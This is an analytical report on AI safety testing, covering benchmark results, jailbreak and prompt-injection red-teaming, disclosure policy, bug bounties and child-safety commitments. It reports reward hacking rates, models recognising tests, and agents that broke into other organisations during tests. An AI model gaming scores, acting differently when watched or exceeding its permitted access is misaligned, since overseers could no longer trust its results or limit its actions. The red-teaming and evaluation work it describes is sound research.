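Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a broader comparison in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

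The ranking changes for prompt injection, which is an attack that uses hidden instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Argon and Flash are different models, but the results are a good reason not to judge a company's safety by one figure.

A low success rate within 15 attempts may also understate the risk, because attackers who can automate their work will make more than 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% rate in 15 attempts would become about 21% in 150. Attempts are not really independent, though, since some defences stop a whole family of attacks.

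Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia. The partnership does not seem to have led to lenient treatment, judging by how Nvidia's model ranked for prompt injection, but a company that both ranks models and works with their makers needs scrutiny.

The non-profit FAR.AI measures how much it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. It found 448 on Grok 4.5, where finding one cost about $58, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding one cost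 about $278. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

The last two models may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks, because FAR.AI deliberately used basic, known ones. But the results do show that the other two developers could have done better with existing methods. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who is blocked by one model can switch to another. One company's excellent safeguards may therefore prevent few incidents until its competitors catch up.

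### Flaws that developers fixed

Scores alone can't show that testing made anything safer. Better evidence comes from cases where a tester found a particular weakness and the developer then removed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both described such cases in September 2025, after work with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An outsider who combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the system but found these flaws after release, so customers were exposed for a while. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on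 weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its protective filters before it deployed them. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic said it responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking just that attack. This is probably the strongest example of testing before release, because the redesign should also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. But the developers reported both cases themselves and had good reason to choose flattering ones, and neither case shows how many flaws the testers missed.

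AISI has also measured how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

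The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is a real improvement. It would stop most merely curious people and give a developer more time to notice repeated attempts and close the account, but a determined group could still spend a day on it. The comparison involves only two models, and experts at a government institute are not typical attackers. Like the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic, it is evidence of safeguard performance and includes no count of incidents.

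It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from shared testing. Developers were strengthening their biological safeguards anyway, partly because their models were nearing the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The testers' reports helped with particular flaws, but nobody can tell how quickly the developers would have found those flaws on their own.

### What else a score can measure

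Some safety tests may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested dozens of language models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and reduced the results to a single capability score. Results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could improve on such a test just by building a more capable model, and then present the gain as progress in safety.

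The criticism did not apply to every test. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks were much less correlated with capability, and more capable models tend to do worse on tests that penalise dangerous knowledge. They recommended that benchmark designers report the correlation and prefer tests on which capability alone doesn't improve the score.

Cisco (2026) repeated the criticism, arguing that many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than they should. It also objected that AILuminate and similar tests use single messages and so understate the risk from attackers who keep adjusting their approach. Cisco sells protection against such attackers, but its second objection is well founded. Ghosh and colleagues themselves cite a preliminary study in which an adaptive attack raised the effectiveness of a prompt from 8% to 78% in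 fewer than five steps. They say an expert attacker would get far more violating answers than appeared in their test results.

The newer results at least partly address whether these tests only measure general capability. All four models in FAR.AI's comparison were leading models when it tested them, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. General capability can't explain a gap that large, so FAR.AI was presumably measuring how much work each developer had put into its safeguards.

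Developers who know a test's questions can train a model to handle them without making it safer elsewhere. MLCommons (2025) says that none of the models it tested were developed with advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the graders. It also keeps some prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the test to look for models that have only learned the old ones. Its rules discourage techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and violators risk a permanent ban.

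Despite these serious precautions, a developer that trains on the practice prompts should do better on the official ones. MLCommons draws both sets at random from the same collection and gives developers the full practice set on request. The developer's score should rise even if its model has learned only how these three suppliers tend to write, which is different from how real attackers will write.

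A chatbot could also score well on AILuminate by refusing to answer anything, since the test counts only violating answers. The network's exercise on agents avoided this by failing agents that refused harmless requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which uses both harmful and legitimate requests to check that stronger safeguards don't make a model useless. Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models themselves, developed the risk categories the index uses.

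Models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one transcript of each kind, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Current models are far more capable, so they may well have closed that gap.

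The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can notice that a situation is artificial without having seen the question before. The network's institutes recommend realistic tasks and tools that produce fewer errors. This should help, but the institutes used simulated tools in their own exercise so that the agents couldn't affect anything real, and few testers will want to give up that protection after the breaches of 2026.

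NIST has also pointed out that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which can teach models reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. An evaluator who relies on automatic scoring can then mistake reward hacking for ability. Evaluators have to read the logs to tell whether a score is too high because the model cheated, or too low because it hit a bug, as in the cybersecurity exercise.

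### Do better scores go with fewer incidents?

A test has predictive validity if its results forecast what happens later, outside the test. An AI safety test would have it if models with better scores caused fewer incidents for the same amount of use. No well-known study compares standard safety scores with incident rates across models. A lesser-known one may exist, but the main tests are not based on it.

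Ghosh and colleagues write that the hazard categories in the AILuminate benchmark were "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The test's prompts come from hired writers instead of real conversations, to protect users' privacy, so the share of violating answers in the test does not estimate the share in ordinary use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which began as a list of problems in an early version of the test, catalogues ways a benchmark can give people a false sense of safety.

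MLCommons defends standard tests by comparing them with crash ratings for cars. It argues that the New Car Assessment Program transformed the industry, and that the market share of five-star cars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% in one large market. The comparison is a good one, but that figure only shows that cars got better at the test. Crash ratings are convincing because researchers can also check them against injuries and deaths on the road. AI has no equivalent record yet. Testers aren't to blame for that, but they shouldn't present a good grade as proof of fewer accidents.

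*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search real ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user was becoming upset. OpenAI then used the models to check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

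The judges also rated GPT-5.1 as more honest and better at following instructions than GPT-5, which matched OpenAI's internal tests. This is mildly encouraging, because behaviour after release changed in the same direction as scores before it. But OpenAI compared only a few of its own models and used its own models as judges. Most of the failures were also minor by the standards of an incident. One of the worst was a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data.

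A good score on one test doesn't rule out other kinds of incident. The two models that FAR.AI ranked most robust came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which disclosed in the same month of 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations. The break-ins don't discredit the ranking, because they happened when models went too far during tests, and FAR.AI measured whether outsiders could misuse a model. Test scores have to be compared with the kind of incident the test covers.

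Checking a test against real incidents also requires a lot of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chatbots each receive a million dangerous requests in a year, and that one gives violating answers to 1% of them and the other to 2%. If one violating answer in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the first chatbot will cause an average of one incident a year and the second will cause two. The first would still have at least as many incidents as the second in about 39% of years, so a researcher looking at a single year could easily conclude that the test was worthless.

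Less serious failures are common enough to avoid this problem. For each version of a model, developers could have independent reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and publish how many the reviewers read and how many contained a confirmed violation. If versions with better AILuminate scores also had fewer violations in these samples, AILuminate would have some predictive validity for everyday failures. The comparison would still not show whether violating answers lead to actual harm, which depends on what the user does next.

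## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties

Outsiders who find a flaw in software usually report it privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Many companies also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. AI developers have adopted both. Economists have measured how disclosure changes the behaviour of software companies and attackers, so the evidence comes closer to measuring incidents than it does for most AI safety measures. But it concerns ordinary software, and a model that gives dangerous advice is a different problem from a program with a bug.

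### How software firms handle a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that thousands of businesses use. The usual steps are:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, through a contact address on the maker's website or a platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports for many companies.
2. The maker confirms the flaw. Its staff reproduce it, rate its severity and check whether someone has already reported it.
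3. The maker writes and tests a fix, or patch, and releases it to users.
4. The researcher or the maker publishes the details, at the latest when a deadline expires. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a limit of 90 days, with a further 30 days for users to install the patch.
5. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue in which users can check whether a flaw affects them.

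Without a disclosure deadline, the maker could ignore the report while attackers found the flaw. If the deadline is too short, attackers learn about the flaw before users can protect themselves. When several companies distribute the same software, they often agree on an embargo, a period in which they all prepare patches and nobody discloses the flaw.

### Why a jailbreak is different

The CVE catalogue's definition covers only flaws that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A chatbot's website clearly has such a flaw if it lets one customer read another's conversations. The definition may not cover a customer persuading the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because the software may be working exactly as its programmers wrote it.

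A jailbreak may also have no single fix. A programmer can often repair a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is no faulty line to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partly effective, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the next user may get the same answer by rewording the request.

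A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, so the person who finds it has to decide whom to tell. Some developers share jailbreaks confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. Testing the model may also have broken the developer's terms of use, so the finder could lose their account or face legal action. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may affect.

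*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI security will fail, partly because nobody has settled who owns an AI vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic. The existing process suits flaws in the software around a model quite well, and most developers who mention such flaws already accept reports about them.

### What developers accept

The broadest survey of disclosure policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), covers 264 companies that make AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Among companies that build their own models, only 8% had no channel.

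Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many of them accepted or excluded some common types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
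| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The companies gave several reasons for these exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. Meta excluded behaviour that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI mentioned issues that it can't fix directly. Google's first reason is convincing when a user gets the model to swear, but much weaker when the user wants help with a weapon, because the weapon could harm other people.

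Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database that involved these companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies mostly covered technical flaws, so a company can run a generous bounty and still pay nothing for reports of the failures that most often make the news. The mismatch may partly reflect press attention, since journalists may find an offensive chatbot easier to write about than a leak of training data.

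Of the disclosure policies that mention AI flaws, 67% include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that don't. The difference probably arises because companies with detailed policies are more likely to include both, so one need not have led to the other.

Since the survey ended in August 2025, OpenAI has widened what it accepts. Its security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026 it added a separate bounty for safety problems that could cause real harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities, including some involving agents. The new bounty excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or information that is easy to find online, according to ITPro's *OpenAI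 is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they have a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rule is practical for the staff who handle reports, but it favours problems that resemble ordinary bugs.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed bounties for ways around a model's safeguards, but warned that running a bounty programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they advise developers to address known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more. The questions they say still need research include how to fix reported weaknesses and how to judge their severity.

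### Anthropic's bounty for its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from a safety bounty on its constitutional classifiers, filters that block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of rules in plain language, used a model to generate examples of permitted and forbidden content, and trained the filters on those examples. The rules permitted help with college chemistry, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.

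Anthropic first tested an unreleased prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so Anthropic revised it.

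Anthropic later reported that the revised filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7% and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Patches for ordinary software rarely have permanent drawbacks like these, so AI developers have more reason than other software developers to leave a known weakness unfixed.

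Anthropic then opened the revised system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions instead of ten. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

The two rounds aren't a before-and-after comparison, because the second had less restrictive filters, different questions and almost twice as many participants. The second round did show that the successor to a system that survived thousands of hours of attack can be broken within about a week. If Anthropic had stopped after the first round, it would have had an impressive result for a system too strict to release.

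Anthropic then offered a bounty of up to $25,000 on an updated version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as part of the ASL-3 protections required by its safety framework. It now has a standing programme for universal jailbreaks in released models with those protections. This is evidence that Anthropic repeatedly looks for weaknesses and revises its safeguards. The automated tests suggest that these safeguards are much better than having none, but none of the results include a count of real attempts to misuse the model.

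Anthropic could get closer to one by searching past conversations, within its privacy rules, for people who had used a technique before a participant reported it, and by counting further attempts after the fix. It may already have some of the tools, since one stated aim of its standing programme is to test whether its monitoring can detect such vulnerabilities.

### Does publication speed up patches?

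*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the main study of disclosure for ordinary software. It combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. It estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

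Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days.

This is a large effect, but the data are observational. Finders may be more likely to publish some kinds of flaw early, and vendors may treat those kinds differently whether or not they are published. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that re-analysed data from the same team, found that in the raw figures public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones, probably because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

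According to the post, patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private, after adjusting for severity and other differences. That would support the original study, but it seems to reverse the model's result. In this type of model a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the combined coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The model also fits poorly, according to the post. The post therefore doesn't independently confirm the original study, and the published estimate deserves some caution.

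Pressure to fix flaws can also come from other companies. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that vendors patched a flaw faster when other vendors shared it, even if those vendors were not competitors. AI developers might likewise fix jailbreaks faster when they work on several companies' models, provided that each developer hears about them.

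### Does publication help attackers?

A faster patch is useful only if it leads to fewer successful attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure attacks directly with 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet as bait. Since a honeypot has no legitimate users, suspicious traffic is easy to recognise. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

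On average, flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public ones without a patch. But the patched flaws had often been public for longer, so this doesn't show that patches are harmful. After accounting for time, the researchers found that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again afterwards. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, probably because attackers used the patch to find the flaw, and attacks then gradually declined.

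This study offers some evidence that patches reduce attacks, but only for flaws that were already public. Honeypots also record attempts rather than successful break-ins. Even a spike in attempts may do little damage if most users have installed the patch, while a single attempt can be disastrous if they haven't. According to the study, honeypots also can't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

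Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws that went through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks didn't change. This supports the objection that publication helps attackers, at least when it comes before users had time to protect themselves.

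A deadline that the vendor believes in can speed up patching just as immediate publication does, without telling every attacker about the flaw on the first day. Those who favour immediate publication argue that users have a right to know about the danger and that vendors ignore private reports, and the evidence on patch speed lends them some support. An earlier theoretical analysis by some of the same economists also found that neither secrecy nor instant publication was best.

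Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, raised a more radical objection in 2004. He argued that finding flaws did little to improve the quality of software and so did not justify the drawbacks of disclosure. If a program has thousands of flaws and attackers are unlikely to find the same ones as researchers, fixing a few will not stop many attacks. This was a serious argument at the time, but it gets weaker as more people find the same flaws.

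### AI and the time available to fix flaws

The 90-day limit is based on the assumption that a flaw will probably stay secret while the vendor works on it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes why security analyst Himanshu Anand thinks this is no longer true. In April 2026 he reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. With so many people finding the flaw, some attackers may have found it too.

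Anand also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced people days. In another case, a researcher agreed to a five-day embargo for a flaw in Linux, but others independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

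Even a rumour about a flaw may be enough for AI agents to find it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports on an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his own agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of it before the public patch came out. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relays the conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

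AI tools have also increased the number of flaws that need fixing. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. An IBM executive had forecast about 66,000 for the whole year. The increase gives maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, far more work, but it doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous, since most of these flaws presumably existed before anyone found them.

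According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in open-source software and reported 1,596 that it had verified over about nine weeks. Outside firms checked a subset and confirmed 90.8% as real. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but only about 6% of the flaws had a visible patch when the security company Tuskira analysed the data. Maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half flaws a day, compared with the roughly 25 that Anthropic reported.

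Tuskira sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about unpatched flaws. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so, and flaws reported near the end of the nine weeks had little time to be patched. Even so, the figures suggest that the bottleneck is now the capacity to fix flaws rather than the willingness to acknowledge them.

Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their disclosure deadlines, arguing that others are increasingly likely to find the same flaw before the old deadline expires. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero will reduce its limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that maintainers will burn out and give up.

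Both sides have a case, but the older evidence supports shorter deadlines less than it may appear to. In the early 2000s, publication could make vendors patch faster if they were able to work faster and needed a push, but a volunteer with a hundred unread reports may have no time to spare. Tuskira estimates that a fix takes three to five months to get from the private report to a business's own systems. If the details come out after 30 days, many businesses will be exposed for months. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helped attackers most when many flaws were coming out at once, as they are in 2026.

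Rushed patches can cause damage. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in a single week of November, and cite reporting suggesting that hurried patching contributed.

Bounties have suffered too, because anyone can now generate a plausible report in seconds. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in 2026 after receiving too many poor or invented reports. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bounty on 1 October for a similar reason and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Unless a company penalizes bad reports, its bounty can now attract spam as well as skilled researchers.

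### What carries over to AI products

The software evidence applies most directly to flaws in the programs around a model, such as its login system, its database or the browser an agent uses. These flaws have definite fixes, and attackers use them to get at someone else's data. AI companies may even have an advantage, because a developer that runs a product on its own servers can fix it for all customers at once, without waiting months for businesses to install a patch. OpenAI, for example, repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

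Prompt injection is harder to classify. It can harm third parties, as ordinary security flaws do, so disclosure and bounties make sense. But the underlying weakness is that the model can mistake text it reads for instructions, and a developer may block one attack without fixing it. Measuring only the time to the first fix would therefore overstate how well the developer had dealt with the problem.

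The studies of patch speed provide hardly any guidance on jailbreaks, because the developer may never clearly fix the problem. A deadline could even encourage a bad fix, such as a filter that blocks little beyond the reported wording. It would be more useful to test the repaired model with many variations of the same technique and measure how much longer a new attack takes, as AISI does for biological safeguards.

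The objection to publication is also stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Users who learn of a software flaw can install a patch, switch off a feature or watch for attacks, but the potential victims of a jailbreak that produces weapons advice can do nothing to protect themselves. The technique may still work on other companies' models. If the developer has released the model's weights, people can keep using the old copy indefinitely, so there may be no safe date for publication.

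Some disclosure is still warranted, because jailbreaks circulate online whether or not researchers publish them, and customers need to know whether a safeguard has failed. For the most dangerous topics, a developer could disclose which safeguard failed, on which models, how long the fix took and how well it held up in a retest, while keeping the working prompts confidential. There is little reason to withhold any details of a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot rude.

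## Child-safety commitments for generative AI

Charities in Britain and the United States were counting sexual abuse images of children long before AI could make them. Their figures give researchers an outside measure of the harm that Safety by Design is meant to prevent. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting abuse images, and All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology, introduced this shared set of AI principles in April 2024. Most of the figures have risen since then, but the largest rise came mainly from one company that was trying to keep its commitment to the principles.

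### What the companies promised

Thorn (2024) announced the principles with nine companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI, Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios) and Civitai (a site where people share image models). Amazon says it joined the same month. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, had also joined by the first annual report, bringing the total to eleven. The eleven did not include xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, or Black Forest Labs, which supplies the image generator for Mistral's products.

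The principles cover three stages of a model's life:

- During development, companies promised to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data and report what they confirmed, to test whether their models could produce it, and to make AI-generated images traceable.
- At release, they promised to block abusive requests and results, to let users report problems, and to assess models before hosting them.
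- During maintenance, they promised to remove from their platforms and search results any models built to make abuse material and any "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

Removing abuse images from the training data is not enough by itself, because a model trained on both innocent pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two. The companies therefore also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio models on both kinds of material. They set no numerical targets, and their promise to make images traceable despite deliberate tampering applies only "as technically feasible".

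### What the companies did

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the first year, to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, link to reports they had already published, or do both. Thorn did not check the answers. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn publish an analysis of what they had not yet done. The report lists such gaps for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. It lists none for Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, though these larger companies may also have had gaps.

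| Promise | Reported progress | Work still to do in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | Google filtered its data, and in 2025 found and reported some abuse material | Anthropic was still setting up a check against lists of known images |
| Test models | Google evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in 2024 | Metaphysic had run only two trial exercises |
| Make images traceable | Civitai and Invoke attached information about the origin to every image | Neither had made sure that it would survive deliberate removal |
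| Block abuse | Anthropic detected and reported 859 uploads of abuse material | Mistral did not check its models' output for abuse material |
| Host models responsibly | Civitai removed 282 models capable of producing abuse material | Civitai did not test new models before hosting them |

Some of the reported figures are less impressive than they look. Mistral said it had audited 100% of its datasets, but this meant applying a general filter for nudity and other adult content. Portnoff and Simpson point out that abuse material can look different from other nude images and that exploitative pictures of children need not contain nudity at all.

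The law also limits testing. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating abuse material even to test a safety system, so developers can't test a model by asking it for such material. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the UK government plans to let designated authorities test whether models can produce it, but UK law doesn't require companies to test before release.

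Civitai published the most detailed figures on use. It detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexual content involving children, but only 191 AI-generated abuse images among the results. The filters may have stopped nearly everything, or some abuse images may have gone unnoticed, since Civitai put the accuracy of its image-scanning software at 75% to 80%. Neither Civitai's counts nor the other companies' cover the period before they signed.

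Thorn's summary *Safety by Design* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the approach "is effective" when companies implement it rigorously. The evidence is that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts, removed hundreds of models and filtered several training datasets. If the companies' accounts are accurate, this is good evidence that they implemented the safeguards and some evidence that the safeguards work, but it doesn't show that fewer children were harmed. Thorn also has an interest in the result, because OpenAI and Amazon use its detection software and Amazon gives it computing credits. To its credit, Thorn published a list of what the companies had not done.

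### Four trends from one charity

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find abuse material online and have it removed. Its main AI figures cover realistic images, which people can't distinguish from photographs and UK law treats as photographs. It records cartoons and other non-photographic images separately.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
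| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| AI still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | About −35% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the combined total, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives the 2025 video count and its percentage rise. The IWF's other figures imply that the number of still images fell, though it did not announce this. If total AI material rose by 14% to 8,029, the 2024 total was about 7,000 items, of which only 13 were videos.

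Neither the fall in still images nor the rise in videos is much evidence for or against the principles, because the IWF's totals don't separate material made with signatories' products from the rest. The counts also depend on where its analysts look, and one person can generate a large set of images of the same child. The rise in videos is so large that it probably reflects a real change, most likely because video generators improved. The rise is also more serious than the counts alone show, because about 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 23% of the AI still images.

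The fall in still images did not last. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (4,586 according to the IWF's annual figure). These totals may be too low. Analysts used to recognise many AI images by their glossy look, but by 2025 some were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

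Children's own reports are closer to a count of victims. The IWF and Childline, a counselling service, run a helpline for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves removed. According to figures relayed by ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board, 420 reports from children in the first half of 2026 concerned images they suspected were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This doubling of the monthly rate is worrying, and it can't be explained by analysts searching harder, although more children may have heard of the helpline.

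### Amazon's million reports

US companies that become aware of suspected abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

The public first heard about this increase in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. It cited 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year, of which Amazon had sent 380,000. But Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons. A ticked box may mean that a user made an abuse image with AI, that a user uploaded an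 existing one to a chatbot, or that a company found one in its training data. All of Amazon's reports were of the last kind, and Amazon said none concerned AI-generated material.

Amazon had scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. This kind of scan compares a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A loose match catches cropped or altered copies that a strict match would miss, but it also catches innocent pictures. Amazon deliberately chose a loose match, removed everything it caught and reported it all to NCMEC.

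Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the 1,098,047 matches were false. Amazon confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Even a scanner that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false matches, because real abuse images are so rare among ordinary ones. For illustration, if Amazon scanned three billion files, a scanner that wrongly flagged only one innocent file in about 2,700 would produce that many false reports.

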